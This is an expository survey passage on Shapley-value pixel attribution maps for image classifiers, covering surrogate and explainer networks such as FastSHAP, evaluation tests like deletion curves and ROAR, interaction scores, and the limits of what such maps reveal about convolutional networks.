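A surrogate is a trained network, so its errors carry into every map that relies on it. Some of these errors come from the choice of training masks, and a surrogate is least reliable for coalition sizes that were rare in training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the choice of masks would not matter, because the best answer for each masked image is the conditional average, however rarely that mask occurs.

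For a digit, three ways of drawing masks give very different mixtures of sizes:

| Masks drawn | What the surrogate mostly trains on |
|---|---|
| With the weights of Shapley's formula | All sizes equally often |
| With KernelSHAP's weights | Half of the masks have at most 20 pixels present or at most 20 missing |
| With a coin toss for each pixel | 99.7% of the masks have 350 to 434 pixels present |

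Frye and colleagues used the first of these. The coin toss would be a poor match for permutation sampling on a digit. Each ordering passes through every size from 0 to 784, and 89% of these sizes lie outside the range from 350 to 434, so the surrogate would have to extrapolate for almost all of them.

Too much training on too little data causes a different problem. Yeh and colleagues proved that the surrogate with the lowest possible training loss returns the average over matching training images, as does the search method that gave every pixel the same score. A flexible enough network approaches that solution as it memorises the training set. Frye and colleagues chose their surrogate's settings by its error on held-out images, which guards against this, and Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularisation (limits on how closely a network can fit its training data) may prevent it.

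A surrogate also learns one particular classifier's outputs, so every new classifier needs a new surrogate. Yeh and colleagues consider a surrogate harder to train than the classifier, because it has to handle every subset of every image. The autoencoder is less accurate but models only the images, so the same one can be used for many classifiers trained on the same data.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) points out that training a surrogate on every partial version of each example makes the training set grow exponentially with the number of features. Three features turn one row of data into six, not counting the empty and complete versions, and *n* features turn it into 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2. The paper suggests training on a sample of these rows, as the training loop above does, so a surrogate can still be trained for 784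 pixels. But because there are so many possible coalitions, almost every one in a later Shapley calculation is new to the surrogate, and its accuracy depends on how well it generalises from similar masks.

Their review of earlier comparisons suggests that using one surrogate for all coalitions reduces accuracy. On tables with few features, separate models for each coalition quite consistently gave more accurate results. A digit has 10<sup>236</sup> coalitions, far too many to train a separate model for each.

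Errors on complete images are easy to check because the surrogate should return the classifier's own output when no pixels are missing. If the classifier gives 0.97 and the surrogate gives 0.90, the scores' total will be 0.07 too low. Comparing the two networks on a few hundred test images shows how common such gaps are. Errors on partly masked images are harder to detect because nobody knows the correct output.

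### Networks that output the whole map

With a surrogate, each coalition takes one evaluation, but an accurate map still takes thousands of orderings. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, trained another network, the explainer, to return all the scores of an image at once. Its loss is the squared error from KernelSHAP's regression, averaged over images and classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

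Here *y* is a class, φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the explainer's score for player *i*, and *S* is a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each image. FastSHAP trains one network, the explainer, to solve it for all images, so what the explainer learns from one image of a 3 helps it explain others. Training requires only values of *v* for random coalitions, not precomputed Shapley values.

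An explainer that reaches the lowest possible loss outputs the exact Shapley values, provided its scores always have the right total. To enforce the total, Jethani and colleagues divide any shortfall equally among the players. If the scores of a digit added up to 0.75 instead of 0.90, each pixel would gain 0.15/784, or about 0.0002. They prove that this step never increases the total squared error of a map, though it can make individual scores worse, such as a rim pixel's correct score of zero. In an appendix to *FastSHAP*, applying the step during training as well as afterwards cut the average error on census data from 0.050 to 0.023.

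The exact values here are the Shapley values of the value function that supplied the training targets. FastSHAP works with any value function, but by default it uses a surrogate trained with a Kullback–Leibler loss instead of squared error. The conditional average minimises that loss too. A perfect explainer would therefore reproduce every error of its surrogate, and an imperfect one adds its own errors to these.

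Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's values with those from KernelSHAP run to convergence, on four tables with 12 to 96 features. The best sampling method, which used reversed orderings, needed at least 200 evaluations to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass, and plain KernelSHAP needed up to 2,000. That accuracy is impressive for a table, but it would not be enough for single pixels in a 784-pixel image, where 200 evaluations cover only a quarter of one ordering.

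For images, they used the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the larger ones of Imagenette, with 196 blocks in a 14 by 14 grid as the players. Accurate Shapley values required too much computation, so they tracked how often a test network still chose the original class as they removed or added blocks, starting with the highest-scoring. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. A good map has a low figure for removal and a high one for adding.

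| Method | Accuracy while removing | Accuracy while adding | Minutes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 460 |
| KernelSHAP with zero baseline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 454 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 5.4 |

FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with a surrogate both estimate the same Shapley values, but each does much better than the other on one of the two tests. At least one set of estimates must therefore be far from those values. Jethani and colleagues describe noise in KernelSHAP's maps, which suggests that it used too few samples, but the tests do not show how large FastSHAP's error is.

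The short time per image excludes training, which took 694 minutes for FastSHAP and 362 for the surrogate that KernelSHAP used. FastSHAP saves time overall only for about 700 maps or more. If its 694 minutes don't include training the surrogate, the threshold is about 1,500 maps.

*Salvage* and *FW-Shapley*, both from 2025, modify this recipe. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, criticise the squared error because it treats probabilities as ordinary numbers and allows predictions below 0 or above 1. Their explainer returns two scores for each patch and class, φ<sup>+</sup> for when the patch is visible and φ<sup>−</sup> for when it is hidden. It adds up the scores that apply to a masked image and passes the sums through a softmax:

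$$u(S)=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^{+}+\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^{-}\Bigr).$$

Training minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between *u*(*S*) and the class probabilities for the masked image. The patch's final score is φ<sup>+</sup> − φ<sup>−</sup>. During training, the method uses its current scores to choose masks that hide or reveal the most important patches, because purely random masks produced too few images with a high probability for the class or too few with a low one.

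For Salvage, Naouar and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier itself on masked images and used it to supply the targets, rather than training a separate surrogate. They compared Salvage with ViT-Shapley, a version of FastSHAP for vision transformers, on four sets of photographs and medical images. They measured the gap between the area obtained by removing the least important patches first and the area obtained by removing the most important first. Salvage scored higher on all four sets, for example 51.3 against 40.3 on Imagenette.

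These results concern the ranking of patches. Salvage's scores need not be Shapley values, because the proof that regression recovers Shapley values requires squared error and a particular weighting of coalitions, and Salvage changes both. Naouar and colleagues call the final scores estimated Shapley values but did not compare them with accurate ones.

*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) keeps the squared error but estimates weighted Shapley values, which let some coalition sizes count more than others and drop the requirement that the scores add up to the output. It draws coalitions according to the new weights, takes their values from a surrogate, and trains a U-Net, a type of network that turns one image into another, to return a score for every pixel. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it did on average 27% better than FastSHAP on the test that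 adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Both methods took 1.4 seconds for 1,000 images. Because FW-Shapley estimates a different quantity, the gain does not show that it comes closer to the ordinary Shapley values.

None of the three papers tests pixel maps on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, although *FW-Shapley* uses Fashion-MNIST to find mislabelled training images. A small digit network would be a good place to measure the explainer's error, which was not possible in the larger experiments. One could train a surrogate and an explainer, run 10,000 orderings on the surrogate for a few dozen digits, and compare the resulting maps with the explainer's, pixel by pixel. Both would use the same value function, so any difference beyond the known sampling error would come from the explainer.

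## How pixel maps have been tested

The tests in this section check whether Shapley values describe what the classifier relies on, mostly by changing the highest-scoring pixels and recording the effect on the output. Comparing a map with a converged reference map measures only how close the estimate is to the true Shapley values, and even an exact map can fail to describe what the classifier relies on. With a black baseline, for example, exact scores may partly reflect how the network responds to strokes broken into specks.

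### Turning an 8 into a 3

Shrikumar and colleagues designed an early test of this kind on MNIST for their DeepLIFT paper. It asks which pixels one should erase to turn an 8 into a 3:

1. Compute two maps of an image of an 8, one for the class "eight" and one for "three".
2. Subtract each pixel's score for "three" from its score for "eight".
3. Erase the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels or 20% of the image.
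4. Record how much the log-odds of "three" against "eight" rise.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's. If the network first gives "three" a probability of 0.001 and "eight" 0.999, the log-odds of "three" against "eight" are −6.9. If erasing pixels makes the two classes equally likely, the log-odds rise to 0. The limit of 157 pixels is generous, since many digits have only about that many non-black pixels.

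The test used a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and 1,000 test images of each original digit. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule raised the log-odds more than the other methods that work backwards through the network. Integrated Gradients did about as well as multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness. The researchers concluded that levelled-off outputs, where plain gradients fail, are not common on MNIST.

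Lundberg and Lee repeated the test with the same trained network to compare KernelSHAP, LIME, the original DeepLIFT and a newer version of DeepLIFT that is closer to Shapley values. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, and LIME scored single pixels instead of its usual superpixels. The methods that estimate Shapley values more accurately did better, as measured by the change in log-odds over 20 random images.

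The comparison used only twenty images, and the methods did not all explain the same quantity. KernelSHAP and LIME explained the network's output, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of the pre-softmax scores. The log-odds between two classes is the difference between their pre-softmax scores, so this mismatch probably gave KernelSHAP no advantage.

A different measure gives mostly the same ranking of methods. *c-Eval* (2019) keeps the highest-scoring pixels fixed and looks for the smallest change to the rest of the image that alters the prediction. If the fixed pixels support the prediction, that change has to be large. On images of 4, 8 and 9, the ranking differed from that of the log-odds test only in DeepLIFT's place on 4 and 8.

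### The deletion curve

The erasing test stops at a fixed number of pixels. A deletion curve continues until none are left, removing pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracking the classifier's output. If *R*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set of the *k* highest-scoring pixels, the area under the curve is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(N\setminus R_k),$$

which is the average output along the way. A lower area is better, because it means that the output falls early.

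In the example where pixel *a* needs *b* or *c*, the Shapley ranking removes *a* first. The outputs are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the area is 1/4. Removing *b* first and *a* second gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and an area of 1/2.

Schut and colleagues computed these areas for Fashion-MNIST. They drew 1,000 test images and kept the 986 for which the network's output was higher on the image than on the baseline. They estimated the Shapley values using MMBS with eight blocks and 1,024 samples. "Smoothed" in the table means they averaged the maps of 25 noisy copies of each image.

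| Method | Mean area | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MMBS | 0.057 | 0.001 to 0.184 |
| MMBS, smoothed | 0.060 | 0.002 to 0.181 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.003 to 0.785 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.093 | 0.003 to 0.264 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.520 | 0.147 to 0.962 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.113 to 0.877 |

The best competing method, a smoothed variant of Integrated Gradients that adapts its path to the image, scored 0.088. Grad-CAM, which enlarges a coarse map from the last convolution layer, was hardly better than a random order. Smoothing more than halved the area for Integrated Gradients but did not reduce it for MMBS, perhaps because averaging over random orderings already removes much of the noise.

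A low area under the deletion curve does not show that the scores are accurate Shapley values. Suppose an output gains 0.8 when pixels *a* and *b* are both present, and another 0.2 when pixel *c* is present. The Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Removing the pixels in the order *a*, *b*, *c* gives outputs of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, with an area of 0.35. The order *a*, *c*, *b* gives 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.30. The second order has the lower area even though it ranks *c* above *b*, whose Shapley value is twice as high. This happens because *b* has no effect once *a* is gone, and a deletion curve records only one order of removal.

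Researchers still use feature-removal tests as a substitute for measuring accuracy. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) trained networks that compute Shapley values and add them up to get the prediction. For tabular data, they compared these values with those of unbiased KernelSHAP run to convergence. For CIFAR-10, they instead measured how the prediction changed when they removed or kept the top features, and concluded that their networks gave more accurate Shapley values than FastSHAP. The CIFAR-10 results are evidence that the networks rank influential features better, but not necessarily that their values are more accurate.

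A curve can also fall steeply because the altered image fools the network. In a test on photographs, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that the curve for Integrated Gradients had by far the steepest initial fall but then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a wrong prediction although the object is still recognisable.

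### Why the choice of baseline decides the winner

The deletion test and the attribution method both have to replace removed pixels with something. If they use the same baseline, every image along the deletion curve corresponds to a coalition in the game that the Shapley values summarise, so the test partly checks the map against the assumptions used to compute it.

The earlier example of a three shows the effect with only two pixels. The output was *s*(1 − *g*), where *s* is a white pixel on the curve and *g* is a black pixel in the gap. A black baseline gives all the credit to *s*, and a white baseline gives it all to *g*. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for each map.

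| Map | Deletion with black | Deletion with white |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, removes *s* first | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| White baseline, removes *g* first | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In each test, the map computed with that test's baseline scores best, although the network and the image are the same. Deleting pixels by turning them black can't show that the network uses the gap, because the gap is already black.

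Schut and colleagues found the same pattern on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. They computed MMBS maps with five baselines and tested each map with all five. The baselines included average grey (the colour the network receives as zero), noise (random colours) and blur (a blurred copy of the photograph).

| Baseline of the map | Delete with black | White | Average grey | Noise | Blur |
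|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **0.011** | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| White | 0.172 | **0.011** | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| Average grey | 0.090 | 0.070 | **0.014** | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Noise | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.018 | **0.005** | 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.017 | **0.016** |

In every column, the map whose baseline matches the test's replacement value has the lowest area. A black-baseline map has an area of 0.011 when the test replaces pixels with black and 0.183 when it replaces them with white, about 17 times as high.

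MMBS has a lower area than Integrated Gradients in all five cases where the map and the test share a baseline, but in only 12 of the 20 cases where their baselines differ. With a black-baseline map and white deletion, for example, the area is 0.080 for Integrated Gradients and 0.183 for MMBS.

Sharing a baseline does not explain the whole advantage, because Integrated Gradients also shared it in those five cases. A deletion test also suits Shapley values better than Integrated Gradients because it never dims pixels. Both factors favor MMBS in the Fashion-MNIST scores above, where the maps and the test all used a baseline of zeros.

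### Retraining after removal

Deletion also produces images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image looks strange rather than because information is missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most fatal flaws of such tests. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the inputs in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was evidently still there.

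Their remedy, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

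The more accuracy falls after the pixels a map ranks highest are removed and the model is retrained, the better the map. To check this method, Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They then ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

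On three sets of photographs, removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation (another gradient method). Two methods that combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, one by averaging the squared gradients and the other by taking the variance of the gradients, did far better than random. Squaring the scores of the first three methods also brought them slightly above random. Squaring moves pixels with strongly negative scores from the end of the ranking to the front, so a test of signed Shapley maps also depends on whether the scores are squared.

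The study did not include a Shapley method, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the retraining test on DeepSHAP, using CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed at its original level until 70% of the pixels were removed, as it did with Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. This is weak evidence about Shapley values, because DeepSHAP's scores can differ greatly from them.

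Testing accurate Shapley maps this way would take a lot of computation, even for small images. Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 training and test images. At the speeds Schut and colleagues measured, mapping them all with 10,000 orderings per image would take more than seven years on one graphics card. MMBS with eight blocks and 1,024 samples would take about 11 days.

A more basic limitation of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the new networks are not the one the map explains. If the original network uses only one of two equally informative strokes, a correct map will cause that stroke to be removed, but a new network can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays high, so the map appears to fail. The retraining experiment with SAGE has the same limitation. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR's results reflect how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than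 they reflect one particular model.

*GANMEX* adapts the test to questions like "why an 8 and not a 3?" It removes the pixels that favour each image's own class over one other class, then trains a classifier on just those two classes. Baselines that resembled the other class did better than a baseline of zeros.

### Leaks and blurred maps

The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a map highlights exactly the stroke of a digit and the test fills it with grey, the result is a grey digit. A retrained network can still classify it, so a good map gets a bad score. Rong and co-workers identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a variant, ROAD, that fills the removed region less conspicuously.

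Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem that affects both tests. Blurring a finished map usually improves its score, even though the blurring uses neither the image nor the network and so can't add information about the network. They compared blurred and original maps for nine methods, three image sets and three removal levels. In the paper's 2026 version, Gaussian blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. A filter that spreads the highest values to neighbouring pixels improved it in 74 and 76.

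They traced this to the shape of the removed area. On a set of bird photographs, they removed half of each image without using a map to choose the pixels. A retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed random single pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can make up for scattered holes but not for a large one.

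Their proof uses an image with two pixels, of which only the first determines the class. A map that ranks the first pixel highest for every network, including networks that use the second, gets the best possible score. Song and colleagues still consider the tests usable, but recommend reporting how smooth each map is. For digits, a map with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would therefore probably have an advantage over a map with single pixels, whatever the network relies on.

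### Separating the test from the map

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a new network for every map. The classifier is fine-tuned once on images with random pixels or patches missing, up to a fixed share of the image. The test then removes a random selection of the highest-scoring pixels, never exceeding that share. Fine-tuning accustoms the network to images with missing pixels, and because the training masks are random, they contain no information about the class or the map.

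The new test, F-Fidelity, was checked on a good explanation method that was made worse in steps by adding random errors, so the correct ranking of the versions was known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. Like ROAR, though, it evaluates a modified network rather than the one the map explains.

Blücher and co-workers proposed a different fix, symmetric relevance gain, in 2024. It uses two curves, one from removing the highest-scoring pixels first and the other from removing the lowest-scoring first. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. If strange-looking images lower both curves by the same amount, the effect cancels. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) reports that each curve alone ranks explanations inconsistently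 when the replacement for removed pixels changes, and that the difference between the curves is more reliable.

It does not remove the conflict between baselines. In the two-pixel example, when the test deletes pixels by setting them to black, the black-baseline map scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the white-baseline map scores −1/3. When the test sets them to white instead, the two scores swap.

Pihlgren and Främling used this measure to compare more than 300 ways of explaining three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into about 49 segments and varied how they drew the segments, sampled the coalitions and turned the outputs into scores. With 4,000 or 8,000 random coalitions, Shapley-weighted regression averaged 24.0%, LIME 25.8% and two simpler averaging methods 25.6% each. With 400 coalitions, the Shapley regression scored 22.3% when each segment had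 an even chance of being hidden, but 17.3% when sampling started with the smallest and largest coalitions, as it does in KernelSHAP's software. The sampling method therefore affected the score more than the choice between Shapley weights and the alternatives.

### Randomising the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and co-workers tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map even when the upper layers were random, so its maps could not be explaining what those layers had learned.

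"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels. The network could only memorise its training images, because the labels were unrelated to the digits. Its Integrated Gradients maps still showed a recognisable digit and could have passed for sensible explanations.

They did not test Shapley estimates, but a black baseline would cause the same problem, because it gives every black pixel a score of zero and so every map shows the outline of the digit. This can make comparisons between maps badly misleading. For example, suppose a digit has 150 non-black pixels and two networks give those pixels completely unrelated scores. If all 784 pixels are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, the expected rank correlation between the two maps is 0.985, because the same 634 pixels are tied at zero in both. If the signs are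 kept, and positive and negative scores are equally common, the expected correlation is zero. A randomisation test on digits should therefore keep the signs or compare only the non-black pixels.

The random-weights test is also easy for a Shapley map to pass. The map's scores depend only on the network's outputs, so they normally change when random weights change those outputs. This is true for any baseline, including one that gives a poor account of what the network uses.

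### Planting the evidence

The right answer is easier to establish when researchers put the evidence into the data themselves. Hooker and colleagues did this with their 16 features, and Frye and colleagues did it with artificial outliers, which they used to compare splicing with conditional removal.

Shrikumar and colleagues did this with DNA. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two short patterns, one bound by the protein GATA1 and the other by TAL1. They trained a convolutional network to recognise whether a sequence contained the GATA1 pattern, the TAL1 pattern, or both. Both patterns are necessary for the answer "both", so each should receive credit. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave the TAL1 pattern no positive credit. Using the RevealCancel rule in the dense layer corrected this.

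*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) also ran a version of this test with digits, adding a small grey square to a corner of each MNIST image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that has learned to use the square makes many mistakes on the test images, which confirms that it relies on the square. A good map of such a network should highlight the square.

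With a fixed baseline or splicing, exact Shapley values are certain to pass an extreme version of this test, in which the network uses only a 4-by-4 square of pixels. The other 768 pixels are null players, so their values are exactly zero. If the values total 0.9, the pixels in the square average 0.056. Estimated values can still fail, which makes the test useful for checking sampling error. Conditional removal would fail even with exact values, because it would give nonzero values to strokes that the network ignores but that reveal the shade of the square.

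A real network trained on decoy digits may use both the square and the strokes. Changing the square's shade shows that the network relies on it, but the correct division of credit between the square and the strokes is unknown.

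## What a pixel map cannot show about a convolutional network

A Shapley map is most useful for stray marks like the grey square. Apart from sampling error, a converged map exactly divides the difference between the output on the full image and the output with every pixel missing. The division applies to one network, one image, one class and one value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed 105 works and concluded that every such method depends on choices of this kind. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them along with the map.

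With a fixed baseline or splicing, a pixel that never changes the output scores exactly zero, so a nonzero score proves that the pixel changes the output in at least one composite image. If a border, a watermark or a stray mark scores well above the sampling error, the network responds to it, at least in such composites. But the rule for missing pixels has to suit the question. A black baseline can reveal reliance on a white speck in the corner but never on a black border, and conditional removal can give a nonzero score to a speck that the network ignores.

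A score of zero does not show that the network's output is independent of a pixel. The pixel may match the baseline, and even a pixel that differs from the baseline can score zero while the output depends on it.

### Two pixels that cancel out

Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two pixels is present and 0 otherwise. Adding the first pixel raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the second lowers it back to 0. Each pixel comes first in one of the two orderings, so its Shapley value is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Yet removing either pixel from the full image changes the output from 0 to 1.

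Edge detection can produce this pattern. Let *a* and *b* be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. Two small filters, each followed by a ReLU, can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

which is the contrast between the pixels, whichever is brighter. Inside a white stroke, both pixels are white and the contrast is 0. Against a black baseline, both therefore score zero. At the rim of the stroke, where *a* is white and *b* is black, *a* scores 1 and *b* scores zero because it matches the baseline. The map puts all the credit for the edge on its bright side, although the filters compare both sides.

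Permutation sampling can detect such cancellation. Each of the two pixels gets a credit of +1 in half of the orderings and −1 in the other half, so its credits have a standard deviation of 1, whereas those of a pixel that never affects the output have a standard deviation of 0. The stopping rule that Covert and colleagues proposed for SAGE already computes these standard deviations, so displaying them as a second map takes no further evaluations. However, the second map does not show which pixels cancel each other.

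Joint effects can also hide differences between pixels. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a model multiplies inputs that vary independently around zero, each input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. The same happens with a black baseline. If a network multiplies the brightness of a faint pixel (0.2) by that of a white pixel (1), the output is 0.2 and each pixel scores 0.1.

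The equal split is a reasonable division of credit, because neither pixel has any effect without the other. But it isn't much help in deciding how to change the image, since turning the faint pixel white would raise the output fivefold, while the white pixel can't get any brighter.

### Scores for pairs and groups

An interaction score measures how much the effect of one pixel depends on another. For pixels *i* and *j*, it is

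$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket compares the joint effect of the two pixels with the sum of their separate effects. The fraction gives every size of *S* the same total weight, as in Shapley's formula. For the two cancelling pixels, the score is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which shows the dependence that the single-pixel scores do not show.

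In the earlier example where pixel *a* needs *b* or *c*, the score is 1/2 for *a* and *b*, which work together, and −1/2 for *b* and *c*, which can replace each other.

A digit image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. To sample all their scores together, one can draw a random coalition and evaluate it as drawn, with each single pixel flipped, and with each pair flipped. This takes 307,721 evaluations per coalition, about as many as 392 orderings need. At the speed that Schut and colleagues measured on Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 coalitions would take about a day and a half. With a black baseline and 150 non-black pixels, only 11,175 pairs remain, and the time falls to about 80 minutes.

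Interactions are much easier to compute between blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. The 65,536 network outputs that give the blocks' exact Shapley values also give the exact interaction scores of all 120 pairs of blocks.

Pair scores can cancel too. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of a given three pixels are present, and 0 otherwise. The bracket for any pair is then −2 without the third pixel and +2 with it, so all three interaction scores are zero. Scoring every group of three pixels would add about 80 million scores per digit.

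One can search for a single influential group of pixels instead of scoring all groups. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) presents MoXI, a method that starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds whichever pixel raises the output most. Each choice accounts for the pixel's interaction with the group chosen so far, so MoXI skips pixels that only repeat what the group already provides. Ranking all 784 pixels takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 evaluations.

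One test of MoXI used images made of four MNIST digits in a two-by-two grid. The network had to add up the different digits in the image, so a second 7 added nothing to the total. When half or three quarters of the image was visible, the network was more accurate with MoXI's selection than with the parts that had the highest Shapley values.

On photographs, Sumiyasu and colleagues used a vision transformer and 196 patches per image. With only 4% of the image visible, accuracy was 90% when MoXI chose the visible patches and 25% when they were the patches with the highest Shapley values. The Shapley values were estimated from only 200 samples, which may have lowered the second figure. MoXI also selects patches by nearly the same criterion that the test measures, so its advantage is not surprising.

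This kind of search can fail when pixels have no effect on their own. In the example where *a* needs *b* or *c*, no single pixel raises the output above 0, so the first choice is arbitrary.

### Different networks, the same map

Shapley values depend only on the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Schut and colleagues list this property, called implementation invariance, among the advantages of their method. It also means that one cannot identify the network's filters, layers or steps of calculation from the map. For example, multiplying a ReLU filter's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the weights applied to its output by 10 changes the filter, but leaves the network's outputs and maps unchanged.

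With a fixed baseline, the networks need not even compute the same function. They only have to agree on the coalitions. The edge detector above has the same output on all four coalitions of two white pixels as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

which depends only on the total brightness. The edge detector measures contrast and the other network in effect counts white pixels. Their outputs differ when both pixels are grey: at half brightness, the edge detector gives 0 and the counting network gives 1. But both networks have Shapley values of 0 and 0 and an interaction score of −2.

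The units inside the two networks do show the difference. In the table, "first unit" means ReLU(*a* − *b*) in the edge detector and ReLU(*a* + *b*) in the counting network.

| Test | Edge detector | Counting network |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the two units, both pixels white | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Their contributions to the output | 0 and 0 | +2 and −2 |
| Only *a* white, first unit switched off | output falls from 1 to 0 | output falls from 1 to 0 |
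| Only *b* white, first unit switched off | output stays at 1 | output falls from 1 to 0 |

One can run the same tests on a trained digit network by recording which images activate a filter and switching the filter off. One can also treat the filters as the players of a Shapley game. The first layer of LeNet-5 has six filters, so computing exact scores requires only 64 coalitions. The scores would show how much each filter contributes to one prediction, and the recorded activations would help show what pattern it detects. As with pixels, the scores depend on what replaces a missing player, for example whether a filter's values are set to zero or to their average over the data.

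DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP compute their scores layer by layer, so they can give different maps for networks with identical outputs. But they still give each pixel a single score, so their maps do not show what a filter does either.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users also cannot generally rely on a map to predict how the output responds to small changes in the image. A map could make such predictions without describing the internal calculation.

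Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the right total. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of functions of one pixel each, each pixel gets the score that the method would give it for its own function alone.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small range around the pixel's current brightness that the user is asking about. Second, the possible networks must be varied enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are varied enough. A black pixel with a black baseline violates the first assumption, but its score is always zero, so it gives no information anyway.

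Four networks that each respond to a single pixel show why the scores fail. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the network's output at 0.8 minus its output at 0.

| Network | Output at 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Score | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | output rises |
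| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | output falls |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | output rises |

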